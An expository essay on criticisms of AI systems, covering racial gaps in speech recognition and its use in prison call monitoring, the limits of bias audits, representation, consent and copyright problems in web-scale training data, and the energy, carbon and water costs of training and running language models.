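In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested speech recognition software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers in the United States. They took 2,141 short clips from each group, matched for speaker age, speaker gender and clip length, and compared the software's transcripts with those of human experts. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words the software substituted, left out or added, divided by the number of words the person said. If a program replaces two words of a ten-word sentence and drops another, its error rate is 30%.

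The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and each of the five products showed a large gap. The rate was highest for Black men, at 41%. The gap was just as large when speakers said identical phrases, so the team attributed it to the part of the software that interprets sounds, not to vocabulary or grammar. If a transcript with more than half its words wrong is considered useless, the software failed on 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

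Those products are now several years old. In 2022, Scott and colleagues tested four commercial systems on 16 people reading word lists and found a smaller gap. In 2026, Ginjala and colleagues ran nine openly available models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans who all read the same prompts. Every model made the most mistakes with Black speakers. The table gives word error rates from the three studies, including rates for three of the nine models.

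| Study | System | Black speakers | White speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues, interviews | Average of five products | 35% | 19% | 1.8 |
| Scott and colleagues, word lists | Average of four products | 20% | 15% | 1.3 |
| Ginjala and colleagues, read prompts | Wav2Vec2-large | 41.6% | 26.3% | 1.6 |
| Ginjala and colleagues, read prompts | Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 1.1 |
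| Ginjala and colleagues, read prompts | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 3.0 |

The speech differs too much between studies for the fall from 35% to 8.5% to measure progress. The 2026 figures can be compared with one another, and they show that the ratio between two groups' error rates can mislead. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest error rate of all nine models for Black speakers, but it made three times as many mistakes with them as with white speakers. Wav2Vec2-large, an older design, looks fairer by the ratio, but a Black user is plainly better off with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B because Wav2Vec2-large gets two in five of Black speakers' words wrong.

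Suppose engineers close the gap in the best way, by improving the results for Black speakers to match those for white speakers. By the 2020 standard for a useless transcript, the old software fails on 23% of clips of Black speakers, so 10,000 clips yield 7,700 usable transcripts. At the white speakers' failure rate of 1.6%, the same clips would yield 9,840, so the repair would add 2,140 usable transcripts.

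If the clips come from lectures or broadcasts and the software captions them, this is almost entirely beneficial. Deaf viewers can follow 2,140 more passages, and the speakers reach more of their intended audience.

If the clips come from telephone calls out of a prison, the repair gives the authorities 2,140 more passages of private conversation to search. Pullen (2025) reports that Alabama, Georgia, New York and other states commonly use speech recognition to transcribe and scan prisoners' calls. Newer products also try to interpret the calls or identify the callers:

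- Securus, a prison telephone company, trained one model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons. In 10News' *AI is now screening prison communications to forecast crimes*, its president describes a tool that can spot when crimes are "being thought about or contemplated".
- In July 2026 LEO Technologies launched software for identifying who is speaking on prison calls, as Stan (2026) reported in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers*.
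- US Immigration and Customs Enforcement has asked vendors about building voice profiles from recorded calls by detainees. Manríquez (2026), in *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees*, found that these would include the people who pick up at the other end.

Prisoners and their families hear a notice that their call is being recorded. Futurism quotes Bianca Tylek, who runs the advocacy group Worth Rises, as calling this "coercive consent", because prisoners have no other way to talk to their families. Making the software more accurate does not answer Tylek's objection, and it extends the monitoring to people whom the software's mistakes had partly shielded.

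Prisons have reasons to listen to calls, such as stopping an attack or a threat against a witness, and anyone who accepts those reasons should want accurate transcripts. Opponents of monitoring also have some reason to want them, because a program that mishears can turn an innocent remark into a suspicious one. At the 2020 error rates, this would have happened more often to Black prisoners. Closing the gap would therefore give Black prisoners fewer false alarms but less privacy, and the word error rate doesn't measure which matters more. It covers much of what anyone needs to know before deciding whether to use a captioning system, but most of the dispute over prison calls is about whether anyone should be listening.

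### Why an audit cannot certify a system

Auditors often rely on biased software. A chatbot may produce millions of replies, too many for anyone to read, so an auditor may use a second program to score them for offensiveness. Blodgett and colleagues cite studies in which such programs rated tweets with features of African American English as more offensive than tweets without them. A chatbot that never used the dialect could then get a lower offensiveness score, and the auditor would record the dialect's disappearance as an improvement.

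An auditor must also choose in advance which groups to compare. In the test by Scott and colleagues, IBM's recogniser got 21% of words wrong for both Black and white speakers, but 35% for Mexican American speakers. An audit of only the first two groups would have found no gap. Each group had only four people, so the figures are shaky, but Ginjala and colleagues found the same problem with far more speech. Whisper-large-v3 had almost the same error rate for Black and white speakers. On a different set of recordings, it got 19% of words wrong for Indian accents and 3.6% for Canadian ones, partly because it invented text, such as repeating "the 1st day of" when given a sentence about an officer named Boyd.

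Companies sometimes run contests, called bias bounties, that invite the public to look for problems their own staff missed. *Bound by the Bounty* (2023) explains that the company then grades the submissions by a rubric it wrote beforehand. Queer participants in a workshop criticised the contests' ability to reveal harms that affect queer people.

Results can also change with the conditions of use. When Ginjala and colleagues added background noise, the model that had been most even across accents went from an error rate 1.8 times as high for the worst-served accent as for the best-served one to a rate 3 times as high. Calls from a noisy cell block may not resemble the recordings a vendor used to test its product.

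Some tests may not measure bias in any useful sense. Van der Wal and colleagues discuss a widely used test of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. The test checks whether the numbers for certain words, such as names common in one ethnic group, are closer to those for pleasant or unpleasant words. Replacing the word lists with others of similar meaning can produce a contradictory result, and the score does not seem to predict bias in finished software that uses the embeddings. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* reports that common tests of LLMs fail to capture allocational harm, the harm that matters most if an employer uses the model to choose whom to interview.

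Van der Wal and colleagues still defend testing a model's internals. It may help engineers find the cause of a harmful output, and it suggests what to check when someone uses the model for something new. These benefits justify better diagnosis but not certifying a model as safe. A single well-documented fault may be enough to reject a system, while a pass covers only the groups, conditions and harms the auditor thought to test. Bias measurement is therefore better suited to arguing against a deployment than to approving one, as long as the test that found the fault is sound.

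### People already subject to the system

The strongest reason to keep measuring bias is that many systems are already in use. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, studied African Americans' experiences with speech recognition and found that its failures left them feeling "othered". Such faults can be documented for the people affected before anyone settles whether the software should exist. A prisoner whose speech is transcribed automatically is in a worse position than a person with an unhelpful phone, because the prisoner cannot switch to another provider. To dispute a transcript, the prisoner's lawyer would want to know how often the program mistranscribes people who speak as the client does. The lawyer could use that figure to ask a court to exclude the transcript, without wanting the program improved.

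Powles (2018), in *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that even apparent success against bias "can have perverse consequences", citing facial recognition that works poorly on women of colour. Fixing it would make these women easier to identify, just as fixing speech recognition makes it easier to monitor what prisoners say. Vendors can learn what to fix from published faults, so a researcher can contribute to this result without intending to.

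A broader worry is that small improvements delay deeper reform. Narayanan thinks the fairness movement has done little to prevent harm, but is unsure whether it has made matters worse, because the claim about delay is hard to test. Narayanan also credits the movement's sustained pressure with some changes. For example, British police altered a risk-assessment program over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. The harm to people who now use these systems or are subject to them seems a better guide to action than an untested prediction about reforms that might otherwise have happened.

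This defence is much weaker for a system that nobody has deployed, since nobody yet suffers from its faults. The reason to measure its bias has to be that the result could change the decision to deploy it. If an agency has already signed the contract and will go ahead whatever the auditors find, the auditors may still get some faults repaired before launch, but they will also give the agency findings to quote as reassurance.

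## The objection to training on very large collections of text

Many of the faults that a bias audit finds in a system come from its training text. In the "Unfathomable Training Data" section of their 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues argued that text gathered from across the web over-represents people who already dominate public life, and that collections of such text have become too big for anyone to check.

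Developers measure these collections in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), an LLM's training text typically contains between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of over 300 billion web pages, which grows by three to five billion pages a month.

### Who drops out before the training starts

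Bender and colleagues argued that even a very large collection of text does not include everyone, because people drop out at every stage between going online and appearing in the training data.

Text collected from the web underrepresents many people, partly because internet access favours younger people and richer countries. It also underrepresents people who are online but don't use, or have left, the sites that developers collect from. OpenAI assembled the training text for GPT-2, its 2019 model, from pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. Harassment drives some people off such sites, and moderation can make this worse. Bender and colleagues cite cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received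 death threats but left the senders' accounts open.

A crawler is a program that collects web pages by following links, so it easily misses pages that few other sites link to. These can include the blogs that some older people in the United States and Britain write about age discrimination. Common Crawl also leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media.

Finally, developers filter the pages the crawler collects. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a program to pick out the Common Crawl pages that most resembled Wikipedia, a set of books and the pages Reddit users had linked to, so Reddit users influenced which pages were selected for this model too. Nobody measured what else this filter removed. Google's C4, short for Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, excludes any page containing one of about 400 "bad" words. Most concern sex, and a few are racial slurs or terms such as "swastika".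 The list includes "twink", a slang word for a young gay man, so the filter removes pages where gay men use the word among themselves as well as pornography.

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) proposes using a quality classifier earlier, during crawling, to send the crawler more often to sites whose pages score well. The paper acknowledges that this may reduce the representation of languages and regions that the classifier scores poorly.

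The argument is convincing about who is missing from the training data but weaker on which opinions remain. Bender and colleagues conclude that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in English training data than in the population. The Reddit survey cannot establish this, because it describes users' age and sex, not their opinions, and GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users linked to, whoever wrote them. A study the paper cites provides closer evidence. It found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums in GPT-2's training text. These counts show that such text is present, but not whether the views in it are more common there than in the population.

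### Value lock and documentation debt

Bender and colleagues use "value lock" for the risk that software built on a language model preserves older, less inclusive ways of talking after society has moved on. In their example, as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered police shootings of Black people more fully and faster, and rewrote articles about earlier shootings to connect them with new ones. A model trained before these changes would keep the older account. They doubt that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up.

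Leading companies now release new models several times a year and let their chatbots search the web, which weakens the doubt that models can be kept up to date. But developers usually add new text to the old text without replacing it. The English part of FineWeb, a large open collection drawn from Common Crawl, covers crawls from 2013 to 2025, so a model trained on all of it learns from a decade of older usage along with the latest. Bender and colleagues also note that news outlets tend to pass over peaceful protests and report violent ones. Retraining doesn't fix this, because a movement that nobody wrote about will be missing from every later crawl too.

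A dataset has documentation debt when nobody documented it during collection and it has become too large to document later. Documentation means a record of where the text came from, what it contains and what the collectors removed. Without that record, people harmed by a model trained on the text have little hope of tracing the cause, and developers cannot fix faults they don't know about. The paper's rule is therefore that developers should collect only as much text as they have budgeted to document thoroughly.

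How much text people can describe thoroughly depends on what "thoroughly" means. If reading and describing a page takes a minute, describing all 365 million pages of C4 would take about 3,600 people working full-time for a year. Describing a sample takes far less work. With 10,000 pages picked at random, a researcher can estimate what share of a collection is about sport to within roughly one percentage point, whether the collection has a million pages or a trillion. But samples miss rare things. If one page in ten million gives somebody's home address and medical history, C4 contains about 36 such pages, and the sample will almost certainly include none of them.

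Software can search every page if the researcher knows what to look for. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched web addresses in the FineWeb collections against a list of government-controlled news outlets and extracted 118 million articles. Developers had been able to train on those articles for some time before anyone published such a count. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) set an AI agent to audit the Slovak part of FineWeb-2, the multilingual collection, without a list of known faults. The agent must find recurring problems, inspect examples and measure how much of the text each problem affects. If such agents prove reliable, a team can reduce more of its documentation debt after collecting the text, and the 2021 rule will permit much bigger collections than it did when people had to read the text themselves.

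Some facts about a collection of text are lost whatever its size. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) describes a carefully documented collection of Somali web text, but the entry on who the writers were reads "Unknown" because the web crawls it draws on never recorded this information.

### What the audits found

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) ran the most detailed early test of the data argument in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. They compared more and less heavily filtered versions of C4, which Google had made from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. Cleaning reduced 1.4 trillion tokens of English to 156 billion. The word blocklist alone removed 30 million pages, which held about a fifth of the text left by the other filters.

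To see what the blocklist had filtered out, the researchers used software to group 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The researchers then labeled pages by dialect, using a program trained on tweets, because they considered it infeasible and ethically questionable to work out who had written them. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English.

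In the finished C4, just 0.07% of pages were in African American English. The blocklist explains little of this, since restoring every page it removed would raise the share only to about 0.11%. Either most of the shortage arises earlier, as the 2021 paper's account of access and crawling would predict, or the labelling program mislabels formal writing by Black authors as white-aligned English.

The pages were also concentrated in the United States, which hosted 51.3% of the 175,000 sampled. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03%, though each has tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is only a rough guide to where a writer lives, since a Nigerian company may rent space in Virginia, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of three thousand to one between the United States and Nigeria.

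Newer audits cover far more text. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) labelled all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 by region, using clues in the web addresses, and then estimated which cultural topics each region's pages dealt with. Each of the 266 combinations of region and topic they checked had at least 50 documents. An earlier version of the analysis, which kept only about a fiftieth of the English text, had appeared to show that the Caribbean was missing altogether, but the full collection contained the missing material. This supports using larger collections, because a bigger crawl includes people whom a smaller one misses.

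The collection covers regions unevenly, and the amount of text varied between them by a factor of more than a hundred. British English had 1.33 billion documents, while Chichewa, as written in Malawi, had 546. About a third of the language and country combinations that the team examined took more than half their documents from a single website. These figures are approximate, since web addresses revealed a region for only a quarter of the documents and the automatic topic labels often disagreed with human ones, but labelling errors could hardly produce differences this large. An older multilingual collection, mC4, is just as uneven. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it contains 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, about as much as a few long novels.

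Filters have not improved much either. For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters, including C4's blocklist, on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the blocklist flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning people described as cisgender. Two students who read a sample would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged for removal. The researchers deliberately favoured sentences on which the filters disagreed when choosing the sample, so the filters' ordinary error rate is probably lower. None of the four was designed to detect private information, and they let a good deal of it through.

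The 2021 paper was right that size does not guarantee diversity. Adding text increases the amount of writing from small groups, but not necessarily their share. The amount matters most for whether a model can answer questions about Jamaican history, while the share probably matters more for how it answers questions that don't specify a country or dialect.

### Text taken without asking

Hardly anyone whose writing is in these collections agreed to its use. This is a separate objection, because even a small, perfectly balanced and documented collection could consist of text that people never meant to give to an AI company.

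A defender can answer that the writers published their words for anyone to read, that search engines have copied web pages for decades, and that no company could ask billions of people for permission. The comparison with search engines is only partly fair, because a search engine sends readers to the writer's page, while a chatbot's answer may make that visit unnecessary. The difficulty of asking everyone is a reason to let writers opt out, for example through a website signal that crawlers respect, more than a reason to assume consent.

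The defence is weakest for people who never published anything. A blogger can license a post about a divorce but cannot consent for the former spouse. Dodge and colleagues thought it likely that C4 contains personal information but did not measure how much. Models can also memorise such details. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce names, telephone numbers and email addresses from its training text, including some that appeared in only one document.

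Most of the legal fight is about copyright. In the United States it turns on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission, depending on such things as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. American courts had not settled whether training qualifies by early November 2026, according to Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. The main cases point in different directions:

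- *Bartz v. Anthropic.* The court held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic settled. National Law Review reports that a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026 to a fund of $1.5 billion for about 482,000 works, which comes to roughly $3,100 a work before costs.
- *Kadrey v. Meta.* The judge thought that training on copyrighted books would usually not be fair use, yet ruled for Meta because the authors had not developed the evidence. Contreras (2026), a law professor, blames "poor lawyering". Other parts of the case continue.
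- *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence.* On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against a start-up that had used summaries of legal points from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to train a competing search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* describes it as the first appeal over AI training and fair use. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes, so it may not decide the cases about chatbots.
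- *The OpenAI cases.* A New York judge, Sidney Stein, is considering a dozen combined suits by authors and newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft. The companies argue that their models "learn" from works without reproducing them. The publishers call it unlicensed copying that yields competing products. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, counted 56 briefs from outside parties.

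Rights holders filed another eight AI copyright suits in November 2026 alone, according to Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*.

None of these rulings would fully answer the objection from consent. Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment was for piracy. Under the same court's reasoning, a company that buys one copy of each book may train on it even if the author objects. If Stein rules for the publishers, AI companies will probably negotiate with the owners of large catalogues, but they are unlikely to contact someone who wrote ten years of helpful posts on a gardening forum.

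### Is size the fault?

Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, endorsed most of that paper and called its section on data "an important read", but thought it was wrong to focus on model size. A small model can also learn from bad text and repeat it, and people who hear that large models are dangerous may conclude that small ones are safe and take less care with them. Goldberg wrote that the paper argues that "size is not enough" but never explains why a training set could be too big. If somebody could collect a huge amount of good text, there would be no reason to expect it to produce a worse model than a small amount would.

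Goldberg seems to be right about representation. A random tenth of C4 would have the same 0.07% of pages in African American English, but a model would have fewer of them to learn from. Shrinking the collection would improve representation only if developers also chose the pages more carefully.

Size does matter for checking and privacy. Rare private details are harder to find in a bigger collection, and Carlini and colleagues found that larger models were more prone to reveal memorised text. A reader who replied to Goldberg pointed out that researchers could search a model of 100 parameters exhaustively, but not one with billions. A team that wants ten trillion tokens cannot consider each source on its merits, so it will tend to take whatever the crawler finds and filter it by machine.

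Goldberg also complained that the paper takes a political position without acknowledging it. Goldberg read it as arguing that models should reflect the world as the paper's writers think it should be, and considered a model that reflects language as people use it at least as legitimate. A program trained on text without slurs cannot recognise abuse, and a historian may want a model that preserves the prejudices of its period. Other readers objected that the paper lists risks and doesn't prescribe a model of the world as it should be. Like Goldberg, Bender and colleagues oppose blocklists that delete every page with a slur, because they remove text by people who have reclaimed the word. The two sides mainly disagree about whether web text records how people use language, and it can't be an accurate record after all the losses at the earlier stages.

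Developers today can also reply that, after a model has learned to predict web text, they train it again on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. A model trained on a great deal of abuse may therefore seldom produce any, and the exposure may help it recognise abuse. This weakens the inference from harmful training text to harmful output, which the 2021 paper relied on heavily. But the later training mostly affects how a model uses what it has already learned, so it is a poor substitute for missing text in Javanese. It also lets the company and its raters choose the values. Guardrails, which are separate programs that block unsafe requests and answers, can repeat the filters' mistakes. Among sentences that a filter had already flagged in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, Meta's guardrail flagged 38% of those about transgender people and 22% of those about cisgender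 people.

### Building within the limits

Several projects have tried to build with text that they can describe and have permission to use. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) presents a permissively licensed collection with Dutch as its main language. It draws mostly on curated sources and leaves out Reddit and Common Crawl to reduce harmful bias. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a multilingual collection of openly licensed and public-domain text. It has about two trillion tokens, over twelve times the size of C4, which shows that a collection used with permission can also be very large. Most of its material is also new, with an overlap of less than 2% of pages in a comparison with FineWeb's thousand biggest sites.

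Training only on openly licensed text seems to reduce performance only modestly at small scale. Two models with seven billion parameters, trained in 2025 on an openly licensed English collection called the Common Pile, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar computing budgets. But the Llama models dated from 2023 and were already well behind the best. The result suggests that licensed text is not much worse per token than unlicensed text. It doesn't show whether there is enough licensed text to train the strongest models, and the biggest training sets hold ten times as much text as Common Corpus.

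*Apertus* (2025) describes a larger Swiss model trained on 15 trillion tokens, including web text whose writers had not licensed it. The developers removed text from sites whose owners had opted out of crawling, even if they opted out after the crawl, and filtered out personal information. They also changed the training procedure to make the model less likely to memorise passages word for word. On multilingual tests, the larger version, with 70 billion parameters, came close to the best fully open models, whose developers publish the data and code as well as the model. This approach meets much of the demand for documentation, but it meets the demand for consent only if not opting out counts as agreement, and many people who write online have never heard of the opt-out signal.

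Asking permission can also make the other problems worse. Books usually stay in copyright for decades after the author's death, so a collection that relies on the public domain contains a lot of old prejudice, which is the value-lock problem again. Official documents are easy to license, but they mostly contain institutional language. To include people the crawler missed, a developer would have to ask them, and some communities want to keep control of their own language.

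The objection therefore applies more to a way of collecting text than to large models. A developer who chose sources deliberately, kept records, searched for private information and honoured refusals would have answered most of it, at whatever size those conditions allowed. Requiring express permission from every writer would allow much less text, and today would probably rule out the largest models in practice. The companies behind the leading chatbots do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these conditions they meet.

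## The objection from energy, carbon and water

A developer with permission to use every page of training text would still need a great deal of electricity. In their 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues discussed this problem before any other, and wrote that for large models "the first consideration should be the environmental cost".

### Who pays and who gains

Training and running large models uses electricity, much of it from fossil fuels, and so adds to climate change. Climate change harms the world's poorest and most marginalised communities first. These communities also gain least from the models, which mostly serve people who have money and speak a well-supported variety of a major language. The objection is that it is unfair to make some people bear a harm for the benefit of others without a good reason, so developers should justify the environmental harm before they build a model.

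Bender and colleagues wrote that the Maldives would probably be under water by 2100 and that floods in Sudan had recently affected 800,000 people. They asked whether it was fair for the people affected to "pay the environmental price" of ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, or for Sudanese Arabic. They added that marginalised people in rich countries are the most likely both to live with pollution and to suffer from a model's biases.

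The argument objects to both harm and unfairness, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. A Dhivehi model as large as the English ones would spread the benefits more fairly but add to the emissions. If every data centre ran on clean power, Dhivehi speakers would no longer be harmed by emissions from other people's models, but they would still have no model of their own.

Nobody can trace a flood in Sudan to a particular model, and a developer may reply that one model's share of global warming is too small to matter. The same could be said of almost any single source of emissions, yet together they cause the warming. The size of the share still affects how strong a reason the developer needs. Driving to the shop for milk needs less justification than opening a coal mine, so the argument depends heavily on how much a model emits.

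### The 284-tonne estimate

The best-known early figure comes from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum's *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). They ran several language models for up to a day each, measured the power the computer drew, and multiplied it by the training times reported in the models' original papers. They then added 58%, the world average for data centres, to cover cooling and other overheads, and converted the electricity to carbon dioxide using the average emissions rate for electricity in the United States.

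Strubell and colleagues' largest estimate was for a neural architecture search, which automatically tries many model designs to find a better one. Google had used such a search to improve a translation model and had reported its length in training steps. Strubell and colleagues calculated that the search would keep a machine with eight graphics chips busy for 274,120 hours. The machine draws about 1.5 kilowatts, so with overheads the search would use 656,347 kilowatt-hours and emit 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide. That is about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel. The search improved the model's score by 0.1 points on a standard measure of translation quality.

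Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked at Google, had access to the company's records for *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. They put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes, so Strubell and colleagues' estimate was 88 times too high. Google had tested the candidate designs on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the best, whereas Strubell and colleagues had assumed that every test was full-size. This mistake alone made the estimate nearly 19 times too high. Google's specialised chips and efficient data centre account for the rest.

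Patterson and colleagues also complained that newspapers presented the emissions from the search as the emissions from training one model. Developers run a search once for a whole type of problem and can then reuse the design. According to the 2019 estimate, training the original translation model without a search emitted only 192 pounds, less than a tenth of the emissions from one passenger's return flight between New York and San Francisco. The correction appeared in April 2021, a month after Bender and colleagues published their paper, which included the 284-tonne figure.

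The correction helps defenders of large models less than one might expect. Patterson and colleagues also estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the number they had just refuted, even though it involved no architecture search. Training later models takes far more energy. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, cites a report that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took 0.31 terawatt-hours to train, about 240 times as much as GPT-3. The final training run also accounts for less than a quarter of the computing that OpenAI and two Chinese companies use for research and development, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*.

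In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, some of the same Google researchers (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) argued that better models, chips, data centres and locations could cut training emissions by a factor of up to 1,000, and that total emissions would fall if the whole field adopted these practices. Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train a leading model has since roughly doubled every year, so the plateau has not yet arrived.

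### What one answer uses

Most people now use models that somebody else has trained, so the energy used to answer queries matters too. The usual unit is the watt-hour (Wh), the energy a ten-watt bulb uses in six minutes. A much-quoted estimate from 2023 put a ChatGPT query at about 3 Wh. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) redid the calculation for newer hardware and shorter answers and got 0.3 Wh. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave an average of 0.34 Wh in a blog post that year, without explaining what the figure covered.

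Google published the most detailed company figures in August 2025. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the electricity used by the machines that serve the Gemini chatbot by the number of prompts. The median text prompt used 0.24 Wh. AI chips accounted for 58% of this, and the rest went to ordinary processors and memory, idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and overheads such as cooling. The figure excludes training, outside networks and the user's device. The study reports that energy per prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year.

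A median can make the footprint of typical use look small even when a few very long answers account for much of the total. Ritchie (2025) pointed out in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?* that Google did not publish the distribution, so nobody outside the company can tell how long the median answer was.

Google's carbon figure of 0.03 grams per prompt depends on how the company accounts for the clean electricity it buys. The grids that supplied its data centres in 2024 emitted 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, but deducting those purchases lowers the rate to 94. Without the deduction, the same prompt would come to about 0.09 grams. Both amounts are tiny, but the choice of rate matters when adding up billions of prompts.

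Water estimates differ much more. Elsworth and colleagues calculated 0.26 millilitres per prompt, about five drops, but counted only the water that evaporates in cooling the data centre, not the water used to generate its electricity. They cite 45 millilitres for a typical answer from the French company Mistral, which assessed its model's whole life cycle. The two figures cover different models and different stages of supply, so the higher one does not show that Mistral wastes water. Where the water comes from probably matters more than the average amount used per prompt. Google plans to cool new sites in dry regions mainly with air, which spares the local supply, but it uses water elsewhere to save electricity.

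Independent estimates for short answers roughly agree with the companies' own figures. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, simulated large models on busy servers and found a median of 0.31 Wh per query, with half of all queries between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. They work for Microsoft, which has an interest in the result, but they used openly available models and public data. They argue that many higher estimates come from tests in which a machine handles one request at a time, while a commercial service handles many together.

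### Long reasoning and agents

The agreement on 0.3 Wh applies only to short exchanges. A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers, and each extra word takes energy. Oviedo and colleagues estimated 3.91 Wh for such a query. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) measured 25 times as much energy for a problem-solving answer as for an ordinary chat reply. Energy use also varies by model. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the models that scored above 80% on a mathematics contest used 1.5 to 50 Wh per correct answer, depending partly on the hardware.

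Agents, which plan a task and carry it out in many steps with software tools, use even more energy. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather recorded 1,138 prompts to Claude Code, a programming agent, over eight weeks in the summer of 2026, according to Fast Company Middle East's *How much energy does agentic AI actually use?*. In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, his best estimate of their total energy use was about 170 kilowatt-hours, or roughly 150 watt-hours per prompt, which is about 600 times Google's median.

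Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, made a similar estimate from personal logs. It came to about 1,300 Wh a day, which Hunner (2026) calculates is 3.7% of an average American's electricity use. Both estimates depend on outsiders' assumptions about the energy used per token.

| Request | Source | Energy | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 Wh | Serving, idle machines and cooling, but no training |
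| Typical query to a large model | Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 Wh | Busy servers and cooling, but no training |
| 100-word message to a free chatbot | Ostrovsky | 0.6 Wh | Serving and a share of the model's development |
| Long reasoning query | Oviedo and colleagues | 3.91 Wh | Busy servers and cooling, but no training |
| Prompt to a programming agent | *The real energy use of agentic AI* | About 150 Wh | One user's estimate from session logs |

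Some of the extra energy comes from the way agents work. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that an agent running its steps one after another used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded server, partly because the chips sat idle while the agent waited for its tools. A commercial service would share those chips among many users, so the difference should be smaller, but nobody outside the companies can measure it. The review *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (November 2026) calls the energy use of agents "largely unexplored".

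### From one query to a data centre

OpenAI reported 2.5 billion ChatGPT queries a day in July 2025. At 0.3 Wh each, they would use 750 megawatt-hours a day, a calculation that also appears in *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026). That is an average of about 31 megawatts. But Ostrovsky reports that xAI built a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days, and that Meta expects to open the first phase of a 1,700-megawatt site by early 2028. If all ChatGPT queries need only 31 megawatts, it is hard to see why anyone would build a site with more than fifty times that capacity.

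Part of the answer is that 0.3 Wh is close to the median, and multiplying the median by the number of queries doesn't give the total. Oviedo and colleagues calculated that a billion ordinary queries would take 0.73 gigawatt-hours, once they included longer answers, spare machines and uneven demand through the day. At that rate, 2.5 billion queries a day need an average of 76 megawatts. If one query in ten calls for long reasoning, the figure rises to about 177 megawatts. If 1% of the queries were agent prompts like Hausfather's, they would add about 155 megawatts.

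Training explains much of the rest. At 750 megawatt-hours a day, ChatGPT's queries would use as much electricity as GPT-3's training in less than two days, but would take more than a year to match Grok 4's training. Data centres also use less power on average than their maximum capacity, and one site may serve many products.

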